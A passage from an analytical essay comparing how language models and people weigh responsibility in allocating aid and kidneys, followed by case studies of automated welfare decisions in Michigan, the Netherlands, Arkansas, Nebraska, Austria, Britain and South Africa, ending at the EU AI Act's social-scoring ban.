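| Reciprocity | Whether the claimant has contributed to society or will do so | Carla gets credit for looking after her father |
| Identity | Whether the claimant belongs to the same group as the person judging | A neighbour does better than a recent immigrant |
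| Need | How serious the hardship is | Dev does better if he would sleep outside |

Only control matches the distinction between choice and circumstance. Most luck egalitarians who weigh responsibility against need would also accept need as a criterion, and Knight would accept a version of reciprocity for carers. But Ana's claim shouldn't depend on how warmly she thanks the fund, and a public agency that favoured people of the same race as its staff would be breaking the law. A system that imitates human judgments of deservingness could pick up all five criteria, and its designers would have to find and remove the ones they didn't want.

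### Fourteen models and $10,000

Lukk tested whether language models distinguish between claimants in this way. He wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent and education, using about 1.3 million real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe to make them realistic. The requests covered 15 scenarios, each with five versions of what caused the problem. He then added names that suggest race and gender, which brought the total to 600 requests.

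One of the rent scenarios has five versions, three of which closely match three of the four tenants. In the first, the claimant lost a job after months of weak sales, like Ana. In the second, the claimant quit in the hope of finding better work, like Ben. In the third, the claimant, like Dev, was fired for missing too many shifts because of drinking. The fourth adds that the claimant has started treatment and been sober for more than 30 days. The fifth gives no cause.

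Lukk gave these requests to 14 models from seven companies. In the most relevant test, Lukk showed a model all five versions of one request and asked it to divide $10,000 among them according to "funding priority". An equal split would have given each claimant $2,000. The table shows the average differences across the models. Lukk calls a cause stigmatized if people tend to blame the claimant heavily for it, as they do for alcoholism.

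| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| External cause compared with self-caused need | $469 more | $336 to $603 |
| Self-caused need compared with a stigmatized cause | $691 more | $543 to $840 |
| Stigmatized cause with stated reform compared with the same cause without it | $795 more | $355 to $1,234 |

Together, the first two gaps put a claimant like Ana $1,160 ahead of one like Dev. All 14 models favoured claimants in the same order, but the strength of their preferences varied widely. Lukk combined the dollar and ranking gaps into one score, measured in standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.33, and the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.46.

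Saying they had reformed more than made up for the difference between claimants with a stigmatized cause and those who had made an ordinary bad choice. On average, a claimant who had stopped drinking got about $104 more than one who had quit a job, and $365 less than one whose employer had made layoffs. Grok 4.20 strongly influenced this result because it gave reformed claimants $3,508 extra. The other 13 models gave them an average of about $586 extra, which might not have been enough to put a reformed drinker ahead of someone who had quit a job.

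The cause of a claimant's problem affected how the models divided money far more than the claimant's race or gender did. When requests differed only in the names, most models split the money equally almost every time. When requests differed only in the cause, the typical model split it equally 3% of the time. Lukk also hid the comparison of names by giving each claimant a different story. The average gap between white claimants and other groups then rose from $36 to $121, but remained far smaller than the gaps between causes.

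Lukk concludes that the models reproduce human patterns of deservingness. The results support this for the order in which the models favoured claimants, but not for the size of the gaps. Nobody asked people to divide $10,000 among the same requests, so people might have given Dev more or less than the models did. Lukk doubts that models should copy the human pattern, and is particularly concerned about them penalising claimants for stigmatized causes.

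The gaps also depend on how the instructions are worded. Lukk repeated part of the experiment with the comparison hidden, and the typical gap between an external cause and a self-caused need was $165. It rose to $381 when the instructions asked who was "most deserving of support", and to $280 when they asked who would benefit most from the money. If a fund told a model to consider only the benefit of a grant, claimants like Ben could therefore do worse than before.

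This last result may reflect forecasts of how much lasting good a grant would do. Someone who is still drinking may be more likely to fall behind on the rent again. Someone in treatment has better prospects as well as a better claim to have taken responsibility. Lukk's requests did not hold the claimants' prospects equal, so the gaps could reflect forecasts, judgments of responsibility or both.

The bonus for reform would also be easy to exploit. The models' only evidence of treatment was the claimant's own statement, which was worth $795 on average. Dev could falsely claim to be in treatment, or he could leave out the drinking altogether. In Lukk's collection of about 195,000 real rent appeals, only about 1% mentioned a stigmatized cause. If a fund had a model read appeals that tenants wrote themselves, it would often reward people for knowing what to leave out.

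### Two patients and one kidney

A study of organ transplants had a very different result. Lok Chan, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer first ran an experiment on people, which they published in 2024 as another chapter of *Responsibility and Healthcare*. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) then put the same questions to language models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*.

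Two patients need the only available kidney. The patient who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B drank heavily, used drugs or smoked. Patient B has since stopped, and a doctor expects both to recover equally well and live equally long. Participants could give the kidney to Patient A, give it to Patient B or decide randomly.

Among the people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B, and the remaining 29% or so preferred to decide randomly. Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 language models. They tested seven of these both with and without reasoning, a setting in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Models chose Patient A 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% of the time without it. Across all the models, 82.6% of the answers were to decide randomly.

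Yet the models still assigned Patient B some blame. In related cases, the patient had either stopped or continued a harmful habit, and participants rated his responsibility from 1 to 5.

| Is Patient B responsible for this? | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

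With reasoning, the models' ratings were almost identical to people's. In both groups, stopping the habit hardly changed ratings of responsibility for the habit itself, but it lowered ratings of responsibility for not getting the kidney by 0.79 points among people and 0.89 among models.

Hosseini and colleagues call the difference between these ratings and the models' decisions a judgment-consequence gap. The models were consistent in one respect, since they tended to agree that deciding on the basis of Patient B's habit would be unfair, rating this statement 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Anderson could defend the lottery by arguing that both patients have the same claim to care, whereas Knight would find it incredible to ignore responsibility when one of them must go without.

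Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning of five of the models. In 279 answers, the model rated Patient B as highly responsible and still chose the lottery. In 97% of these, it acknowledged his responsibility and then gave fairness as a reason to set it aside. This makes it unlikely that the models had overlooked his habit. But the researchers sorted the answers mostly by keyword search, and a model's explanation doesn't necessarily reveal what produced its answer.

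In a test on five of the models, between 73% and 80% of answers favoured the lottery, whether the option was to decide randomly, flip a coin or leave it to chance. The format of the interview mattered more than the wording. In the main experiment, the models answered a series of questions about several patients in one conversation. When each question came in a separate conversation, the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64%.

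A few models behaved quite differently from the rest. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A and never chose the lottery, so it was stricter than people. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern overall, but it chose Patient B about 20% of the time, which few people did.

### Whether the patient knew the risk

The experiment also varied what Patient B had known. In one version, he knew that his habit could cause kidney failure. In another, he didn't know but could easily have found out. In a third, he had no easy way to find out, and most people around him didn't know either.

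This changed people's ratings only slightly, but it changed the models' ratings far more. On a seven-point scale, people's average rating of Patient B's responsibility for his kidney failure varied by only 0.41 points, and their rating of whether it was his own fault that he missed the transplant varied by 0.61.

| Rating by the models, from 1 to 7 | Patient B knew the risk | Patient B could not easily have known |
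|---|---|---|
| He was responsible for his habit | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| He was responsible for his kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Missing the transplant was his own fault | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Deciding by his habit would be unfair | 5.30 | 6.21 |

The share of models' answers that gave the kidney to Patient A also fell, from 24.2% to 7.5%. In other versions, a person or an AI system had wrongly told Patient B that his habit was safe. The models treated him much as if he could not have known the risk, and the source of the bad advice made little difference.

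Here the models' ratings are closer to luck egalitarianism than people's ratings. Arneson held people responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their choices, and a smoker who had no way to learn about kidney failure did not deliberately gamble with his kidneys. Yet ignorance made little difference to people's ratings of fault. Some people may have used "responsible" only to mean that the habit caused the disease, which would be true whatever Patient B knew, but that doesn't explain their ratings of fault.

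How closely models and people agreed about responsibility also depended on the case and the wording. They agreed closely on whether Patient B was responsible when the case didn't mention ignorance. They disagreed strongly about fault, which people rated 4.84 on average and models only 2.90. A model might answer yes when a fund asks whether Dev was "responsible" for losing his job, but no when the fund asks whether eviction would be his own fault.

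### Why money and kidneys produced different answers

The models Lukk tested gave more money to people who were not to blame, while most of those in Hosseini and colleagues' kidney study did not favour such people. The two studies tested mostly different models, but this can't fully explain the difference, because both included Claude Haiku 4.5. That model gave more money to Lukk's blameless claimants. But when Hosseini and colleagues asked it about a smoker who needed a kidney, with reasoning switched off as in Lukk's study, it chose the lottery every time.

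One difference is that a model can divide money but not a kidney. If it had $4,000 for Ana and Dev and left the average gap of $1,160 between them, Ana would get $2,580 and Dev $1,420, or about 65% and 35%. The closest equivalent for a kidney is Segall's weighted lottery, with a 65% chance for Patient A, but the questionnaire didn't include one. A model that gave responsibility some weight would have had to choose between giving Patient B an equal chance and giving him none.

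The offer of a lottery may also have mattered, since it gave the models an explicit way to treat the patients equally. But an equal option is not enough to make models ignore responsibility. Lukk's models could split the $10,000 evenly, and they did so almost every time when only the names differed but hardly ever when the causes differed.

The threat of death doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Hosseini and colleagues also asked about a smoker who needed a hip replacement, where no one's life was at stake. The models chose the non-smoker 23% of the time, compared with 16% when the smoker needed a kidney and 12% when the smoker had lung cancer. Most answers favoured the lottery in all three cases, and the differences between the cases were not statistically significant. The models may follow a norm of equal treatment in medicine that they don't apply to fundraising appeals, but Lukk's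 appeals included medical bills.

The studies also introduced blame differently. Lukk's claimants explained their problems in their own words, and the basic instructions never mentioned fault. The kidney questionnaire presented Patient B's habit as a possible reason to refuse him and included a question about whether using it would be unfair. This wording may have encouraged the models to choose equality, which would fit the fall in random decisions when each question came separately. But explicit moral language doesn't always have that effect, since the gaps between claimants grew when Lukk asked who was most deserving.

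Perhaps the most important difference is in the patients' prospects. Patient B had given up his habit, was unlikely to relapse and would do as well with the kidney as Patient A. He therefore corresponds to the claimant in Lukk's study who is in treatment. That claimant got only $365 less than the blameless one, while the claimant who was still drinking got $1,160 less. Much of the apparent conflict disappears if the models mainly penalise people whose problems seem likely to continue.

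Other results also fit the explanation that models seem willing to choose between patients when they have some reason other than blame. In the hip replacement case, smoking made complications after surgery more likely, which gave a medical reason to prefer the non-smoker. Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning, chose the non-smoker 85% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues also discuss an earlier kidney study by John Dickerson and colleagues, in which the patients differed in age, number of dependants and general health. Models in that study rarely chose to flip a coin.

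A better test would ask the same models to give a single $2,000 grant to Ana, give it to a sober Dev, or hold a lottery, with the two claimants' needs and prospects equal. If the models chose the lottery, they were probably responding to the claimants' prospects in Lukk's study. If they chose Ana, the difference would come from how they treat rent and medical care. The rent fund would need to know which explanation is right, because a model that penalises poor prospects would treat a careless tenant who has found a new job better than a blameless one who can't find work.

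### What agreement with people would justify

If a model did make the same decisions as most local people, the fund would have some evidence that the public would accept its decisions. Public acceptance matters to an agency that depends on taxpayers. Almås and colleagues found a link between people's views of fairness and their support for redistribution, which suggests that people care whether decisions match those views. If a county had already chosen a rule after public debate, officials could also check a model by comparing its decisions with those of people told to apply that rule.

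But agreement with people would not show that a model's decisions were right. People in the spectator experiments held workers responsible for decisions in which they had little real choice, and people in the kidney study made little allowance for ignorance. A model that matched them perfectly would repeat these mistakes, if they are mistakes, in every case it handled.

Agreement between a model and people would not show that the model had the facts right, either. In an experiment, everyone reads the same description and accepts it as true, but the rent fund has only Dev's application and a few records. A model and a panel of citizens could agree that a man who ignored an offer of treatment deserves less help, and both would be wrong about Dev if the clinic had sent its offer to his old address.

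The fund would also have to decide whose judgments the model should match. A model that agreed with most Norwegians about luck would disagree with many people in China. Even within one group, some people disagree with the majority. About a third of the people in the kidney experiment did not choose Patient A. A model that always chose Patient A, roughly as Llama 4 Scout did, would give the most common answer every time but still disagree with that third.

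*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a simpler setting, telling models and people that they were pirates dividing treasure and asking whether they found their own share acceptable or wanted to swap. Nobody in the story was needier or harder-working than anyone else, so the experiment did not directly test judgments about responsibility. Models agreed with people most when a share was very large or very small, which is also where people agreed most with each other. The researchers then trained two of the models further on the human answers, and one of them, Phi-4, improved on some questions mainly by giving the most common answer, without getting better at telling fair shares from unfair ones.

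Ana's case may be like the very large and very small shares, since most people who want to compensate bad luck would help her. People disagree about Ben's and Dev's cases, and the fund would want help with those most. A high overall rate of agreement could come almost entirely from applicants like Ana, so the fund would need to report agreement separately for the disputed cases and count how many people on each side the model matched.

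It would also have to test the decisions themselves. In the kidney study, the reasoning models agreed with people almost exactly about how responsible each patient was. Officials who asked only that question might have expected the models to give Patient A the kidney.

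## Welfare systems that had to judge intent, effort and need

Governments already run systems that make decisions like the rent fund's, some of them for millions of people. Each system measured something that a law treated as relevant: whether a claimant meant to deceive, how many hours she worked, how likely she was to find a job, or whether she could support herself. None measured responsibility as philosophers or economists define it. Courts, auditors and researchers later examined many of the results, so there are figures on how often the systems were wrong and evidence of the harm their mistakes caused.

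### Fraud by default in Michigan

Unemployment insurance law usually separates a claimant who makes a mistake from one who lies. Both must repay money they should not have received, but only the liar pays a penalty. In Michigan the penalty could reach four times the overpayment, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide who had lied. A federal appeals court reviewed how it worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). In outline:

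1. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' wage reports and other records, and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked whether she had intentionally given false information. She had ten days to reply. The questionnaire often went to an online account that she had stopped using when her benefits ended.
3. If she didn't reply, or picked an answer that the program treated as incriminating, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud and demanded the money and the penalty.

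Some mismatches arose because employers reported pay by the quarter, and the system could spread that sum evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose Ana earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, was then laid off, and truthfully reported no earnings for the other seven. Spread evenly, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden seven weeks of pay. If she had drawn $300 a week in benefits during those seven weeks, the state would demand $2,100 back and a penalty of $8,400.

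The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. By August 2015, MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without any human involvement, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Some of the people the agency cleared of fraud had still received too much money, but they hadn't lied to get it.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state settled for $20 million.

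Better wage data would have prevented many of the false mismatches, but it would not have stopped the system from inferring a claimant's state of mind from a mismatch. A claimant might have failed to answer the questionnaire because she never saw it or because she was hiding something. The 44% error rate in cases that staff handled also suggests that human review doesn't solve the problem when staff have the same file, with no evidence of intent in it, although those cases may have been harder.

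### Intent and gross negligence in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance, based on an estimate of their income and childcare hours. They settle up with the tax administration later, and many end up owing money. Parents who couldn't repay at once could normally ask for instalments that suited their income. The tax administration refused this to anyone it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, which could leave a family unable to manage a debt it could otherwise have repaid.

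Officials often assigned the label using standard criteria, including the size of the debt, without investigating what the parent had known or intended. When the government had files re-examined in 2020, it found the label unjustified in well over 90% of them.

Debt was an especially bad proxy for intent because the law itself made the debts large. A parent had to pay part of the cost of childcare herself, and if she couldn't prove that she had paid her full share, the tax administration reclaimed the whole allowance. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €11,000, and the parent had receipts for only €800 of the remaining €1,000. She would owe €11,000 because she couldn't document €200. An official who took that debt as a sign of bad intent was mistaking the harshness of the rule for evidence about the parent.

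From 2013 the tax administration used a risk model to help select applications for checking, and for part of that time one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020 and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. Because of the model, foreign parents were checked more often, and a receipt missing from a check could cost them a year's allowance. The model didn't assign the intent label or set the amount to be repaid.

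Parents who appealed got little help, because until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment. A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021, and tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

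### Eighty hours a month in Arkansas

Hours of work look much easier to measure than intent. In June 2018 Arkansas began to require some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, to spend 80 hours a month working, studying, volunteering or looking for work. The state started with people aged 30 to 49 and used its own records to excuse many of them. The rest had to report their hours every month, at first only through a website. Anyone who did not report for three months lost cover until the end of the year.

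About 18,000 people lost Medicaid cover under Arkansas's work requirement before a federal judge stopped it in March 2019. *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas* (Sommers et al., 2019) reports a survey of low-income adults there and in three other states. The survey found that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. A third hadn't heard of the policy. The share of people in the targeted age group without insurance rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018, and employment didn't rise measurably.

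When nearly everyone complies, even a small obstacle can cause more wrongful removals than correct ones. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 950 work enough or are exempt and 50 do not. If one in ten of the 950 can't get through the website, the state wrongly removes 95 people. Even if it also removes all 50 of the others, about two-thirds of its removals are wrong.

The mistakes had serious consequences. A 2020 follow-up study by Sommers and colleagues found that, among people who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, about half had serious problems paying medical debts and 56% had delayed care because of the cost. Most people who had lost cover regained it after the judge's order.

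### The same rule across most of the country

A federal law of July 2025 imposes a similar requirement on adults who have Medicaid through an expansion that 40 states have adopted. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) puts this group at nearly 20 million people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) describes the agency's view that Medicaid should be "a short-term hand up, not a lifetime handout" for able-bodied adults, and that the requirement should help states put people who can't work first.

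The law separates choice from circumstance through its list of exemptions. People with a substance use disorder are exempt, and so are family members who care for a disabled person, so Dev and Carla would probably keep their cover without working. Ana and Ben would both need 80 hours of activity a month. Officials have no reason to ask why either of them lost a job, so Ana's layoff, which gave her the strongest claim on the rent fund, doesn't help her here.

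States have to check all this twice a year for each person. The procedure in Nebraska DHHS's *Medicaid Work Requirements*, a set of slides from the state's health department, is roughly as follows:

1. The state searches the information it already has for a qualifying activity, an exemption or a temporary hardship.
2. If it finds one, the person doesn't have to do anything.
3. If it finds none, it asks the person for more information.
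4. Anyone who doesn't supply this within 30 days may lose cover or have an application refused.

Much of the search relies on pay. A person meets the requirement in any month she earns at least $580, the equivalent of 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 (National Council for Mental Wellbeing, 2026). Income is convenient because employers report it, but it's a poor measure of effort. Someone who earns $29 an hour reaches $580 after 20 hours. A self-employed cleaner who works 90 hours and clears $540 also meets the requirement through her hours, but no payroll record shows them, so she has to prove them herself. Rawls objected to letting talent determine what people receive, and this system makes compliance easier to prove for people whose talents earn them higher pay.

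Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026. In Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), an official said the state can use income and health care data to confirm automatically that about 74% of people comply or are exempt. The first results look much better than those from Arkansas. ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months* (2026) reports that more than nine in ten people whose cover came up for renewal in July and August qualified. The state refused to renew cover for 533 people and found that 43 of them (8%) had not met the requirement. Most of the 533 had not shown that they were working or exempt, and the figures don't show how many of them actually were.

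Some of those people might have lost cover under the old rules too. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that 53% of the people Nebraska removed from Medicaid in September 2025, before the work requirement began, lost cover because they hadn't completed the renewal process. The requirement adds to what people must prove to stay covered.

People whose eligibility can't be confirmed from existing data are likely to have the least stable lives. Wage records cover full-time employees and medical claims cover patients with a diagnosis, but neither shows odd jobs done for cash or an illness that no doctor has recorded. Some people must provide proof at a difficult time. Nebraska DHHS's *Work Requirements* explains that the state automatically excuses people in a county with a qualifying emergency, but that a person who has been in hospital must submit a declaration. ABC News' *As work requirements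 kick in for Medicaid* (2026) reports that at least six states will require documents from people who say they are too sick to comply.

Many states aren't ready for Medicaid work requirements. Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on eligibility systems and verification tools. Pradhan and Liss (2026) report in *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* that the federal rules published in June upset months of preparation. On 13 November the federal government told states that they need not remove anyone before July 2027, but they still have to run the checks from January. States have until 11 December to decide whether to use the extra time, and about a dozen have said they will. Iowa planned to start on 1 December without it.

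The requirement may change again. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse it, and a federal court in Boston has ruled in favour of medically frail people who objected to the rules for qualifying. If the requirement stays, analysts cited by Tradeoffs expect 3 million to 8.6 million people to lose insurance by the end of 2028.

The food assistance programme SNAP gives some idea of the risk. The same law extended its work requirement to more people, and participation fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than the Congressional Budget Office had predicted. In Arizona it fell by about half, and ABC News reports that state officials attributed this to the state's own struggles to introduce the rules. A sudden change in how hard Arizona's residents work is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

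### Scoring jobseekers in Austria

A research company built a statistical model for Austria's public employment service, the AMS, to predict who would find work and sort jobseekers into three groups. People in the high group had at least a 66% chance of three months' work within the next seven months. People in the low group had less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. Everyone else was in the middle group, which would get the most expensive help, such as training. The AMS thought people in the high group would manage without it and people in the low group would gain too little from it.

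The developers published the weights for one version of the model in 2018. A person starts with 0.10 points, and her characteristics add or subtract points. The largest deductions that concern personal circumstances are these:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Caring duties, counted only for women | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |

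The model turns a total of s points into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). A healthy man under 30, with every other characteristic at its baseline, has 0.10 points and a 52% chance. If Carla is 52, she has 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.70 − 0.15 = −0.89 points and a 29% chance. A man of her age who looked after his father in the same way would lose no points for caring and would have a 35% chance.

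The developers of the model used by the AMS, Austria's public employment service, reported accuracy of roughly 80% to 85%, so it would have put about one person in six in the wrong group. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, criticised the model for building past discrimination into decisions about future support. The AMS replied that the model only described how employers treat people, and that counsellors would make the final decisions.

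Both sides could be right about the numbers. If employers avoid women over 50, a model that ignores sex and age will predict badly. But sex, age and disability are circumstances in every version of responsibility-sensitive fairness, so a low score based on them is, if anything, evidence that Carla deserves more help. The Allegheny County model used similar statistics about disadvantage, but it moved disadvantaged people up the queue, while the AMS would have moved some of them away from its best programmes.

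Accuracy matters less than usual in this dispute, because predicting who will find work or become homeless doesn't show who would gain most from help. Someone whose chance of finding work would rise from 20% to 45% with training is a better candidate for it than someone whose chance would rise from 50% to 55%.

The AMS had tested the model and planned to use it nationwide from January 2021. The Austrian data protection authority prohibited this in August 2020 because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. A court lifted the prohibition in December 2020, but in December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set aside the court's decision and sent the case back.

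### Choosing Universal Credit claims to review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model for a more limited purpose, to flag requests for benefit advances that may be fraudulent. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, usually wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. An official reviews the requests that the model flags.

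In February 2024 the department tested whether the model treated groups differently and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis, and The Guardian reported it that December. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, because officials make the final decision.

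Outsiders can't tell from a disparity alone whether the model is unfair. If younger claimants did submit more false claims, a good model would select more of them. Outsiders would also need to know what share of the selected claims in each group turned out to be false. The published version left out how large the disparities were and which groups they affected.

Figures do exist for another of the department's models, which selects housing benefit claims for investigation. In a pilot, 64% of the claims it rated as high risk were wrong in some way. The campaign group Big Brother Watch found that in ordinary use the share was between 34% and 37% in each of three years, so nearly two-thirds of the people officials investigated were receiving the right amount.

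The department can reasonably answer that a review is not a penalty, and that finding an error in one case in three is far better than choosing at random. This is a much safer use of a model than Michigan's, provided that the official examines the evidence and payment doesn't stop during the review. For a claimant who asked for an advance because she had no money for food, a two-week delay causes much of the same harm as a refusal.

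### Need in South Africa

The last of these systems was meant mainly to measure need. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults aged 18 to 59 whose income is below R624 a month. Recipients must not unreasonably refuse work or education, but how they became poor makes no difference. Anderson would approve of a rule like that, but the system still went badly wrong.

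The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepted applications only online. It checked each applicant's identity against government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asked the banks how much money had come into the applicant's account that month. If the deposits exceeded R624, it refused the grant. If the bank's figure conflicted with the databases, SASSA used the bank's figure.

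A deposit is a poor proxy for income, because it may be a loan or money that someone is holding for a neighbour. Money transferred within a family can also be counted twice. Suppose a woman earns R650 and sends all of it to her husband, who does the shopping. They have R325 each to live on, well below the limit, but each account has received R650, so the agency refuses them both. A man who earns R2,000 in cash and keeps it at home passes the check, so the rule also gives people a reason to avoid banks.

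Approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. The automated checks can't explain the whole fall, because the regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and ended applications by other routes. The government raised the limit to R624 later that year, after another lawsuit.

Nobody has a reliable count of the mistakes. The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, which challenged the regulations in court, relied on a 2021 report by researchers and a National Treasury team. It estimated that the system wrongly rejected 35% of the people who qualified, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this from how often people change jobs and the fact that the employment data was one to two years old, without re-examining refused applications.

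In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government. Twala (2025) noted that all parties accepted that the databases were unreliable, and called it absurd to expect poor people to keep the state's records up to date. He held that both the database and the bank checks were unreasonable and unfair. He also redefined "income" as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and "financial support" as regular payments to which a person has a legal right, so gifts and single payments would no longer count.

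He also found that the government had kept the checks in order to reduce the number of recipients. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. The Treasury argued that his definition of income could cost up to R60 billion more a year. With that much money at stake, the choice of proxy looks more like a budget decision than a technical one, yet nobody had to defend it in parliament.

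Refused applicants could appeal, but the regulations barred them from submitting any evidence they hadn't provided at the start. A woman who learned that the agency had mistaken her sister's school fees for income could not send in the receipt. Twala struck out this rule, which the government had already conceded was too narrow. He let the agency keep asking applicants how they would obtain basic necessities without the grant. Some people will find that question as humiliating as the revelations Wolff had in mind.

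The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* describes the arguments. Counsel for the social development department and SASSA said about 15 million people were on the system and having staff decide each case would cause "administrative paralysis". He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. Counsel for the Treasury said that no system is perfect and that the checks prevent fraud. Counsel for the other side answered that a government that wants fewer recipients should openly change the criteria.

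Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had not given judgment by 25 November, and that the government has put off a permanent basic income policy until it does. About 8 million people receive the SRD grant. The High Court's order is suspended until the appeal is decided, so the government can keep expanding its digital checks (Daily Maverick, 2026). In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice complains that the Treasury is pressing SASSA to apply the same kind of check to grants for children, disabled people and pensioners. The institute is a party to the case, but if it is right, the checks will have spread to other grants before the appeal court decides whether they are lawful.

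Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar whose organisation has joined the appeal as a friend of the court, argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions aren't inherently unlawful but need monitoring. That seems right, since the bank check would have done much less damage if failing it had led to a phone call.

### What perfect records would have changed

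Supporters of automation can argue that these failures came from poor data and administration, and that better records would prevent them. One way to test this is to imagine that each agency had complete and accurate records but kept the same rules.

| System | What accurate records would have prevented | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Mismatches that came from averaging wages | Findings of intent without evidence of intent; the fourfold penalty |
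| Netherlands | Some disputes over what parents had paid | Full repayment for a small shortfall; debt as a sign of intent |
| Arkansas | Most of the lost cover | Loss of health insurance for the few who worked too little |
| Austria | Some people in the wrong group | Less support for some people because of disadvantages they didn't choose |
| South Africa | Refusals because of outdated databases or misread deposits | An income limit below the food poverty line; too small a budget |

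The case for better data is strongest where eligibility depends on a plain fact, such as hours worked or regular income, and Nebraska's results support it. If the state can confirm from its own records that three-quarters of people qualify, those people don't have to fill in forms or answer questions about their lives. Going back to paper would mean asking everyone for proof, which many people in Arkansas failed to provide. Some of this automation is therefore worth having to reduce wrongful refusals.

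How an agency uses a match matters as much as how accurate it is. Nebraska uses its first search only to approve people, while Michigan and South Africa used theirs to refuse them. An outdated record does little harm if the state just has to ask for more information, but if the record is used to refuse someone, she loses her income. An agency could therefore automate approvals and leave every refusal to an official who has spoken to the applicant. It would pay some people who don't qualify, but for a grant of R370 a month, that is usually a less serious mistake than leaving someone without food.

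Better data wouldn't help much with judging intent. An accurate wage record can show that a claimant's report was false, but not whether she lied or misread the form. Investigators can look for other evidence, such as forged documents or false reports that continue after a warning. That takes time, so it is practical for a few serious cases but not for 40,000 in under two years.

Much of the harm also had nothing to do with responsibility-sensitive fairness. No luck egalitarian would take €11,000 from a parent over a missing €200, and most would say that the parents and the Michigan claimants suffered bad brute luck caused by the state. As Olsaretti's point about stakes implies, even a correct finding of fault doesn't justify whatever penalty the law attaches to it. A legislature could repair the harsh Dutch law and the nearly useless South African appeal without giving up the idea that people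 should answer for their choices.

But applying the principle on a large scale does create one problem. Judging responsibility takes a conversation and some knowledge of the person's life, which agencies with millions of claimants can't manage for everyone, so they substitute something a computer can count. In Michigan and the Netherlands, officials then treated the count as that judgment and labelled people dishonest because of an unread message or a large bill. A rule based only on need can also fail, as South Africa's did, but claimants aren't accused of anything when it does.

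### The European ban on social scoring

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some systems that score people on their conduct, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 5 applies to public bodies and private companies. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to at least one of two things:

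- unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one in which the data originated
- unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour or its seriousness.

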